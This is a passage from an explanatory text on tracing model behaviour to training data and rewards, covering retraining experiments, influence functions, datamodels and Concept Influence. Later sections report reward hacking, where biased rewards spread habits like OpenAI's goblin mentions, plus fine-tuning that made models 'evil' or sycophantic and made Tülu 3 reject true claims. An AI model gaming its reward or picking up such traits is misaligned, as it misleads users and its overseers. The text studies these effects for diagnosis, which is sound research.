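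The product Kᵢ · W_y is the same for every input, so a table of these products is a global explanation of the model's last step. In effect, this step is an additive model with concepts as its features. How the network computes the strengths kᵢ from the text is still as hard to follow as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. These models differ in much more than the concept module, so Guide Labs' smaller training runs with and without the module better show how much interpretability reduces performance. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the reduction was small and did not grow with scale, though this is untested at the size of the leading models. The benchmarks also leave out the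 work of labelling. Guide Labs had to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and annotate more than a trillion tokens of training text with it.

A variable's label may not describe everything the variable represents, even though the model's arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's scores would still add up, and turning the variable down would have exactly the predicted effect, but anyone who read the label would miss part of what the model was using. Volunteers who saw only the words associated with a concept rated the library's labels 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. This is good evidence that the labels make sense, but it can't rule out that a variable in the trained model carries extra information. An auditor could check for this by comparing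 how strongly "sports" is active on passages that differ only in the gender of the people they describe.

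## Testing what the training data contributes by changing it

All the methods so far describe a finished model, but they don't show whether the model relies on a feature because of its training data. The most direct way to find out is to change the data and train again. In terms of f = A(D, seed), the analyst keeps A fixed, replaces D with a version that differs in one property, and measures how much each model relies on the feature.

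### The procedure and its controls

1. Choose one property of the data, such as how strongly a feature is correlated with the label, and predict which way reliance should move.
2. Build versions of the training set that differ only in that property, by selecting different examples, editing the inputs or adding counterexamples.
3. Train on each version with the same algorithm, using several seeds.
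4. Measure every model's reliance on one test set that includes cases where the feature and the label disagree.
5. Compare the difference between versions with the spread between seeds.

Selecting examples won't always work. In the bank's records, every card limit is a quarter of the borrower's income, so no subset of borrowers separates the two. The bank would have to edit the inputs, for example by replacing the limits with random numbers. If the retrained models then used income, the bank would know that its original model used the limit because the limit predicted repayment. It still wouldn't know why that model had used the limit rather than income, which predicted repayment equally well, because that depends on the learning algorithm.

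Most mistakes happen in step 2. Deleting counterexamples also makes the dataset smaller and can change how common each label is, so the comparison set should match the reduced dataset in size and mix of labels. Retuning the training settings for each version changes A as well as D.

Some reliance on a correlated feature can also be correct. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two features, one of which always indicated the right label 90% of the time. They varied how well the other one did, averaged over 10 runs, and subtracted the reliance that the best possible classifier would have. What remains is excess reliance. (It also depended on how easily the network could extract each feature, which is a matter for tests of the algorithm.)

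### The worked example with a varying correlation

The two-feature example shows what to expect. As before, Y = X₁ + ε, and the features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The learning algorithm is now ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. With unlimited data, it minimises

E(Y − β₁X₁ − β₂X₂)² + λ(β₁² + β₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives (Σ + λI)β = Σe₁, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σe₁ = (1, ρ) holds their covariances with Y. With λ = 1, this is a pair of equations:

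2β₁ + ρβ₂ = 1

ρβ₁ + 2β₂ = ρ

Their solution is β₁ = (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²) and β₂ = ρ/(4 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, for example, β₁ = 1.19/3.19 = 0.37 and β₂ = 0.9/3.19 = 0.28.

The model's error is (1 − β₁)X₁ − β₂X₂ + ε. If the features have correlation r where the model is used, its expected squared error above the noise is

(1 − β₁)² + β₂² − 2r(1 − β₁)β₂

For the model trained at 0.9, the first two terms add up to 0.473. If the correlation persists, subtracting the last term, 0.318, leaves 0.15. If the correlation vanishes, the last term is zero and the result stays at 0.47.

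| Training correlation | β₁ | β₂ | Error above noise, same correlation in use | Error above noise, no correlation in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

X₂ gets weight because the penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one, and at high correlation the two features are nearly interchangeable. Without a penalty, the coefficients would be (1, 0) in every row, so the data has this effect only in combination with the algorithm. The values in the last two columns change in opposite directions. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would think the model in the last row was the best of the three, although it is the worst once the correlation is gone.

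Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive a similar result for linear networks without an explicit penalty. If the training examples form clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight on the feature that marks a cluster has size πm/(s + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. With m = s = 1, the weight is 0.09 for a cluster with 10% of the data and 0.33 for one with half of it. If s is zero, the weight doesn't depend on the cluster's share. Variation within clusters therefore shrinks the weight, as the penalty does in ridge regression.

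The example also shows how step 4 can mislead. In the model trained at 0.9, X₂ has a permutation importance of 0.32 on data like the training data. This equals the rise in error when the correlation vanishes (0.473 − 0.154), because shuffling X₂ removes the correlation. On test data where the features are already independent, shuffling X₂ does not change the error on average, so its importance is exactly zero, even though the model still uses X₂ and has a higher error as a result.

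On such data it is better to look at individual examples where a cue suggests one label but the true label is another. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a text classifier predicts the cue's label more often on such examples than on texts without the cue.

### Repainting ImageNet

For the best-known experiment of this kind, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored about 96%, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 22%.

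They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the objects' outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%.

They also checked that the edit had worked as intended, as anyone who edits training data should. They trained networks that could use only 9 × 9 pixel patches of an image. The right label was among such a network's top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the repainted version, so the repainting had removed most of the local information. They also used different techniques to make the training and test images, so the result was less likely to come from familiarity with one technique.

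The network trained on repainted images started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the experiment added a second dataset rather than replacing the first. This probably makes the result stronger, since the earlier training favoured texture.

The second half of the paper's title, that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, is less well supported than the first. Training on repainted images alone cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. Accuracy rose to 76.7% only in the network trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that this network's shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of the ordinary network, so its better accuracy can't have come from a higher shape bias. Training on both kinds of image without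 the final step gave a shape bias of only 34.7%, which suggests that a network keeps using texture when texture is informative for half of its images.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the conflict-image test. The texture in these images covers the background as well as the object, and it often includes small shapes, such as parts of chairs. A network might also prefer texture in a conflict without needing it in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. With a modern training recipe, it kept 62% after shuffling, so the algorithm matters here too.

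These percentages are hard to compare because the edits were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Their objections to the conflict images are good, and "texture bias" is too simple a description of what these networks use. But the objections weaken the data experiment much less, because the same test, with the same flaws, gave 22% before the repainting and 81% after it.

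### Moving pneumonia between hospitals

The X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. Ranking Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

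This suggested that the network was using which hospital a patient came from, but the hospitals also differed in their patients, scanners and labelling. So Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

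| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pattern matches the ridge example. As a patient's hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the networks did better on patients from the same two hospitals and worse on patients from Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it can't be due to something peculiar to Mount Sinai's sick patients.

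The differences within the Indiana column are less convincing than the gaps between the two AUC columns, which are much larger. Only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme set (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. Zech and colleagues also give only one result per set and don't report how results vary across random seeds.

Hiding the metal token that technicians place on patients would not have fixed the problem, because other parts of the scan also reveal the hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the scans from these two hospitals, and on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. Balancing the pneumonia rate between the hospitals is a better remedy because the hospital then no longer helps predict pneumonia, even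 if the scan still reveals it.

Later work suggests that data from a single institution can have similar problems. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. They redrew the training set 200 times to investigate the gap. Redrawing shows how much results vary by chance, which the pneumonia experiment did not measure.

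### Features a network has learned and features it uses

When changing the training data changes how much a network relies on a feature, the network may have learned different features, or it may have learned the same ones and weighted them differently. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished these possibilities using Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the bird matched its background in training. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classified worst, and again with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey.

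| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The correlation strongly affected which feature determined the network's answer but had almost no effect on how well the network could recognise birds. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise birds.

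This suggests a repair that takes little computation, known as deep feature reweighting or last-layer retraining. The last layer of a classifier is a linear model whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set of data in which the unwanted correlation is absent. On the Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the network has to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the images show blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both, because the correlation had helped with the common cases.

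In the two-feature example, X₁ and X₂ would be the frozen features. Refitting the coefficients on uncorrelated data changes them from (0.37, 0.28) to (0.50, 0) and reduces the error on uncorrelated data from 0.47 to 0.25.

Last-layer retraining could help because the new data is better balanced or because of the retraining itself. Some earlier studies found gains even when the new last layer was fitted to data as unbalanced as the original. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both the original training data and the retraining data while holding the amount of data fixed, and gave the ordinary networks the extra data too. Across four datasets and three seeds, retraining tended to help only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original training data. They attribute the earlier gains mostly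 to hidden forms of balancing, such as giving more weight to examples the network got wrong.

Last-layer retraining can't supply features that the network never learned. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which probably gave them many of their bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the two halves always indicated the same class in training, a new linear layer could still recover the harder feature well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Retraining only the last layer on repainted ImageNet raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 81.4%. So most of the repainting's effect came from changes in the earlier layers.

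### Planting and removing correlations in language-model data

Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, most simply by filtering the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) started from restaurant reviews and kept only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't, which left 4,038 training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) planted a similar correlation in training data for Llama 3 8B. Compared with a model trained without the correlation, the model trained with it was less accurate on test reviews in which the correlation was reversed. Telling the model in its training prompts to rely on ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the correlation was still in the data. The same correlation can have quite different effects depending on the text around it.

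In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tied sentence patterns to subjects by training OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own grammatical pattern. Accuracy was 90–94% with the familiar pattern, even when they replaced key words with antonyms, but usually fell by 40 to 50 percentage points when they used a pattern from another subject. However, a model that relied on the pattern was not clearly making a mistake, because they had deliberately worded every pattern as a vague association between two things, which often made the pattern the best clue to the intended fact.

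The most informative experiment is in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), because it removes correlations that developers had accidentally put into real training data. The model was Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built by further training Llama 3.1 on public data. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". In its training data, 93% of answers to such problems contain the phrase, over 100,000 in all. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the data and retrained, the model never used it on these problems, which rules out the original Llama training as the source. They also trained models on many mixtures of examples with and without the phrase, and the models used the phrase more often when more of their examples contained it.

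Their other experiment concerns a more harmful habit. In about 250 training examples, the user asks when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues varied the number of these corrections, and separately added examples in which the claim was true and the model answered normally. Using fewer corrections reduced the false denials, as did adding more true claims. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

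The rest of the data also mattered. The 250 examples belong to a collection of about 11,000 that trains the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole collection lowered the general rate of denials. Changing only the 250 examples would not have revealed this effect.

Murray and colleagues did not repeat the later reinforcement learning after changing the data. In the published versions of Tülu 3, the later stages strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, without a clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. The results are therefore better evidence of where a habit starts than of how strong it will be in the released model. Each mixture also needs its own training run, which is practical for a small model but rarely for the largest ones, whose developers mostly rely on estimates that don't require retraining.

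## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples and rewards

Changing the data and retraining works when someone already suspects that a particular property of the data causes a behaviour, but often people know only the behaviour. Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant who then defaults, and the bank wants to know which past borrowers led to that decision. The bank could leave out one borrower, retrain, and see whether the decision changes, but testing a million borrowers this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of this test from a single trained model. Datamodels estimate it from many models, each trained on a random subset of the data.

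### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics. Imagine giving training example z slightly more weight in the training loss and letting the model's parameters settle at their new best values. The influence of z on a test example t is the rate at which the loss on t changes as that weight grows:

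influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. It captures how hard z pushes on the parameters and in which direction. An example that the model already predicts well has a gradient near zero, while an outlier has a large one.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the push into a movement. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where the loss curves steeply, the others hold the parameters in place, and where it is nearly flat, a small push moves them a long way.
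- ∇L(t) captures how much that movement matters for the test example.

A negative influence means that more weight on z would lower the loss on t, so z helps. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −1/n times the influence.

The two-feature example shows why the Hessian matters. Take a linear regression on X₁ and X₂, which have correlation 0.9, with squared error and no penalty. If r is the true answer minus the prediction, the gradient for an example x is −2rx, and H is twice the covariance matrix Σ. Removing z then changes the loss on t by

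(2/n) × r_t × r_z × (x_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ x_z)

Suppose n is 1,000, and z and t have the same features and both have r = 1. If the features are (1, 1), the last factor is 0.2/0.19 = 1.05, and removing z raises the loss on t by 0.002. If they are (1, −1), the factor is 3.8/0.19 = 20, and the loss rises by 0.04. Removing the example whose features have opposite signs raises the loss 19 times as much, because few other examples constrain how the model divides its weight between X₁ and X₂. Without Σ⁻¹, the factor would be 2 in both cases.

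In the bank's records, income and card limit are perfectly correlated. A linear model could shift weight from one to the other without changing its training loss, so H has no inverse and the formula is undefined. A penalty on large coefficients would make H invertible, but the influence scores would then depend partly on the penalty.

Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, retrained the model, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Some harmful examples had the same label as the test image, such as an oddly written 7 that made the model less sure about another 7. A search for similar images would have missed these.

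The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neural networks usually violate both assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) collects the theoretical objections. The usual repairs to H move the estimate away from the effect of leaving one example out. That effect varies a lot between training runs, and it can miss the combined effect of groups of examples. H also has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers approximate it for large models. K-FAC does so layer by layer, and the crudest approach drops H and compares gradients directly.

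### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat training as a black box and fit a simple model to its results:

1. Choose one input x, such as a test photograph.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its output on x. They used the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
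4. Regress the output on which examples each subset included.

The regression has one yes-or-no variable per training example:

predicted output on x = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ × [example i is in the subset]

The weight θᵢ estimates how much including example i raises the output. The analyst predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their weights. Ilyas and colleagues used a lasso, which sets most weights to zero, because most training examples should have little effect on the output for any one photograph.

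Random subsets also reveal the influence of duplicates, which leave-one-out tests miss. Suppose the margin on x is 1 if the training data contains at least one of two identical photographs, and 0 otherwise. Removing either photograph alone doesn't change the margin, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. When each subset includes each photograph with probability one half, adding one raises the margin only if the other is missing, which happens half the time. Each photograph therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and the two weights add up to 1, which is how much the margin falls when both are removed.

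For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets. Each took 17 seconds on one processor, or about 59 days of processor time for all of them. They used the same networks for every test photograph. On new random subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 retrained networks. The predictions also held for subsets far from random. When the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen examples and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96.

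They also used the weights to look for the smallest set of training photographs whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test photograph. For about half of the 300 test photographs they examined, removing 250 or fewer training photographs was enough. For the most fragile 20%, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best of the other methods they tried, which included influence functions, needed over 600. They confirmed more than 90% of these sets by retraining networks without them.

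Datamodels describe the learning algorithm's typical results, so the bank could use them to find which borrowers in the training data usually affect a prediction. But the model it deployed could be an exception.

### Cost and reliability

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues) describes a choice between methods that need little computation but are unreliable for neural networks and methods that require thousands of trained models. Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers studying these models mostly use influence functions with an approximate Hessian.

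Other approaches also work from a single training run. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards a text it generated, and slightly away from it, and look for the training samples whose loss changes most. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) split a prediction exactly into contributions from every training example at every step of training. Storing every contribution takes memory proportional to the number of steps times parameters times examples, so in practice they add up contributions or skip steps. Even an exact split doesn't show what would happen without an example, because removing it would also change every later step.

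Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most careful test of influence functions for language models. They chose a property, such as correct use of "anymore", which needs a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), and trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that have it. Removing those sentences cut the largest model's accuracy on such words from 86% to 54%, close to guessing, so the model had learned the rule largely from those sentences. The researchers then checked how many of the ten training sentences that influence functions scored highest had the property.

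The share of the top ten that had it varied widely, reaching at most 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", 51% for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the share was at most 35% for models trained on a collection of openly licensed texts and 26% for those trained on Wikipedia. In a closer look at the Wikipedia models, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method rescales every gradient to the same length.

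*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which also found that the most influential examples often shared many words with the query. It also cites evidence that BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the sources of facts at least as well as influence methods. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, BM25 found every reflexive but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

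A sentence that mentions only Paris may still have made the model more likely to answer "Paris". Removing the sentences that mattered for each fact, including many that mentioned only one of its two parts, lowered accuracy on the facts Wikipedia supports by just 3.2 percentage points, so models seem to learn many facts indirectly. For grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and others in which removing highly ranked sentences without the target construction hurt accuracy more than removing random sentences. The ranking may therefore identify influential sentences correctly but miss the text that states the fact, which is usually what people want.

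*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim about the data and not report the methods that didn't support it. An auditor should ask for results from more than one method and for a retraining test of the examples that matter.

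### Concept Influence

Tracing a single answer to training examples is a poor way to find the source of a general trait. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer mainly to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

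Concept Influence, which they introduced in February 2026, replaces the loss on one answer with the strength of a concept direction v in the model's activations a:

influence of z on concept v = −∇(v · a(t))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that more weight on z would strengthen the concept. The score omits the minus sign, which only reverses the ranking. For the revenge answer and a direction for "evil", the top examples were about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

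Replacing H with the identity matrix and dropping further terms gives two other scores that take much less compute. For a given training prompt, Projection Difference subtracts the activations for the answer the model would already give from those for the training answer, then measures how far the difference points along v. Vector Filter skips the subtraction and measures only how strongly the training answer expresses the concept. It can therefore give a high score to an example even when the answer the model would already give expresses the concept just as strongly.

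To test the scores, they used four fine-tuning datasets covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extremist opinions, dangerous advice, security holes or wrong reasoning. Training on such flawed examples, like training on risky financial advice, can also harm a model's answers on other topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and scored every example. Then they removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

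Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave Qwen an evil score of about 1%, and the selected examples gave one roughly ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than influence functions on all four datasets. It took about as long, but the approximations were far faster:

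| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two slow methods don't include approximating H⁻¹. At these speeds, a million examples would take over 13 days with influence functions and about 16 hours with Vector Filter.

Filtering and retraining is the right test, because it checks a ranking by how the data affects a model. But half of each dataset was bad by design, and much of it was obviously bad. A filter that simply recognises dangerous medical advice would do well without estimating any effect of training, and Vector Filter is close to such a filter. The mathematics dataset is harder, because wrong sums don't look malicious. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples there, and Projection Difference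 was less reliable than influence functions. This is a serious weakness, since people most need help tracing a behaviour when its source doesn't resemble it.

The fast methods did better on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

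### Tracing an explanation itself

We can also trace a global explanation back to training examples. The bank might ask which borrowers in its training data made the model rely so heavily on the card limit. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2024) studies this kind of question for the cost of recourse, which is how much a rejected applicant would have to change to be accepted. The average cost over all rejected applicants describes the model as a whole.

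Their algorithm trains a network on one example at a time and recomputes the explanation after each step. The change in the explanation is that example's contribution, which they average over many random orders of the examples, much as SAGE does for features. Recomputing the cost of recourse exactly each time would be too slow, so they approximate it with the gap between the network's scores for "reject" and "accept".

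Artelt and Hammer tried this on 1,000 German credit records and on data from 442 diabetes patients. In almost every case, removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining made recourse easier. Removing random examples, or those that mattered most for accuracy, often made it harder. So the examples that most affect an explanation can differ from those that most affect accuracy. The same algorithm could use any explanation that reduces to a number, such as a permutation score, but they have no guarantee for removing many examples at once. That matters for shortcuts because when nearly every borrower's card limit follows their income, no single borrower has much effect on the model's reliance on the shortcut.

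*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to trace interpretable units inside a language model back to training data. It then changes the data to check whether the units develop differently.

### Where the goblins came from

Some behaviours come from rewards rather than from examples. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is part of the learning algorithm A in f = A(D, seed), so searching the training data D for the behaviour's source can fail. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and the company explained why in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

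The investigation began after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

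With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", an optional personality that instructed the model to be playful and acknowledge the world's strangeness. These responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

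The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures rose under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

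OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy personality to the model in general, and it suspects a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning, so a rewarded habit can also enter D. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

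In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Only some of these steps changed anything:

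| Step | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions rose after GPT-5.1 | Correlational | Any other change between versions could be the cause |
| Mentions clustered in the Nerdy personality | Correlational | The instructions alone may invite goblins |
| The reward favoured creature words | Correlational, for the same task | Answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways |
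| Mentions rose with and without the instructions | Correlational | Another reward or dataset may have raised both |
| OpenAI retired the personality, and mentions fell | Intervention on the product | The instructions went away, but the trained model stayed the same |
| OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data | Intervention on training | It made both changes together and reported no result |
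| OpenAI told Codex to avoid goblins | Intervention on the instructions | This has no bearing on the habit's origin |

The drop after March is weaker evidence of the reward's role than it seems. Two thirds of the mentions came from the Nerdy personality, so mentions would have fallen when that personality disappeared even if the reward had played no part.

The comparison of rewards is the strongest evidence, because it holds the task fixed and identifies a specific mechanism. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, answers that mention them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was. OpenAI could test what causes the difference without training anything, by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in answers it has already scored and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the reward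 would be responding to the word itself rather than to a generally playful style.

### What a retraining test would add

Rescoring would show which answers the reward scores higher, but not how the reward changed the model. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train four versions from the same checkpoint, covering every combination of training with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without creature words in the fine-tuning data. It would need to train each version with several seeds, then compare how often they mention goblins without the Nerdy instructions. If the habit spread directly from the reward, it would still appear in the version trained with the reward on filtered data, but if it spread mainly through recycled answers, filtering would remove most of it.

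*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes such a comparison on a small scale. It trained models to write code in two conditions that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. The model, tasks and amount of computation stayed the same. Each condition had five seeds, and the experiment covered three model families.

Other experiments have tested parts of OpenAI's explanation on other models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately added biases to the reward. When the bias favoured certain words, the biased reward kept rising on both datasets while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, the model did not learn the favoured behaviour, perhaps because it rarely produced that behaviour and so was rarely rewarded for it. Similarly, rewarding mentions of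 goblins would increase them only in a model that already mentions goblins sometimes.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always included the word "goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and measured how often the model mentioned goblins under the other prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while a habit learned under some of the other prompts appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

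They explain the difference by how close a prompt's persona is to the model's default one, measured by comparing average activations. For goblin mentions and three other behaviours, the further the training prompt was from the default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also tried first training the model to give the same answers under a playful prompt as under the default. The gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others then shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points.

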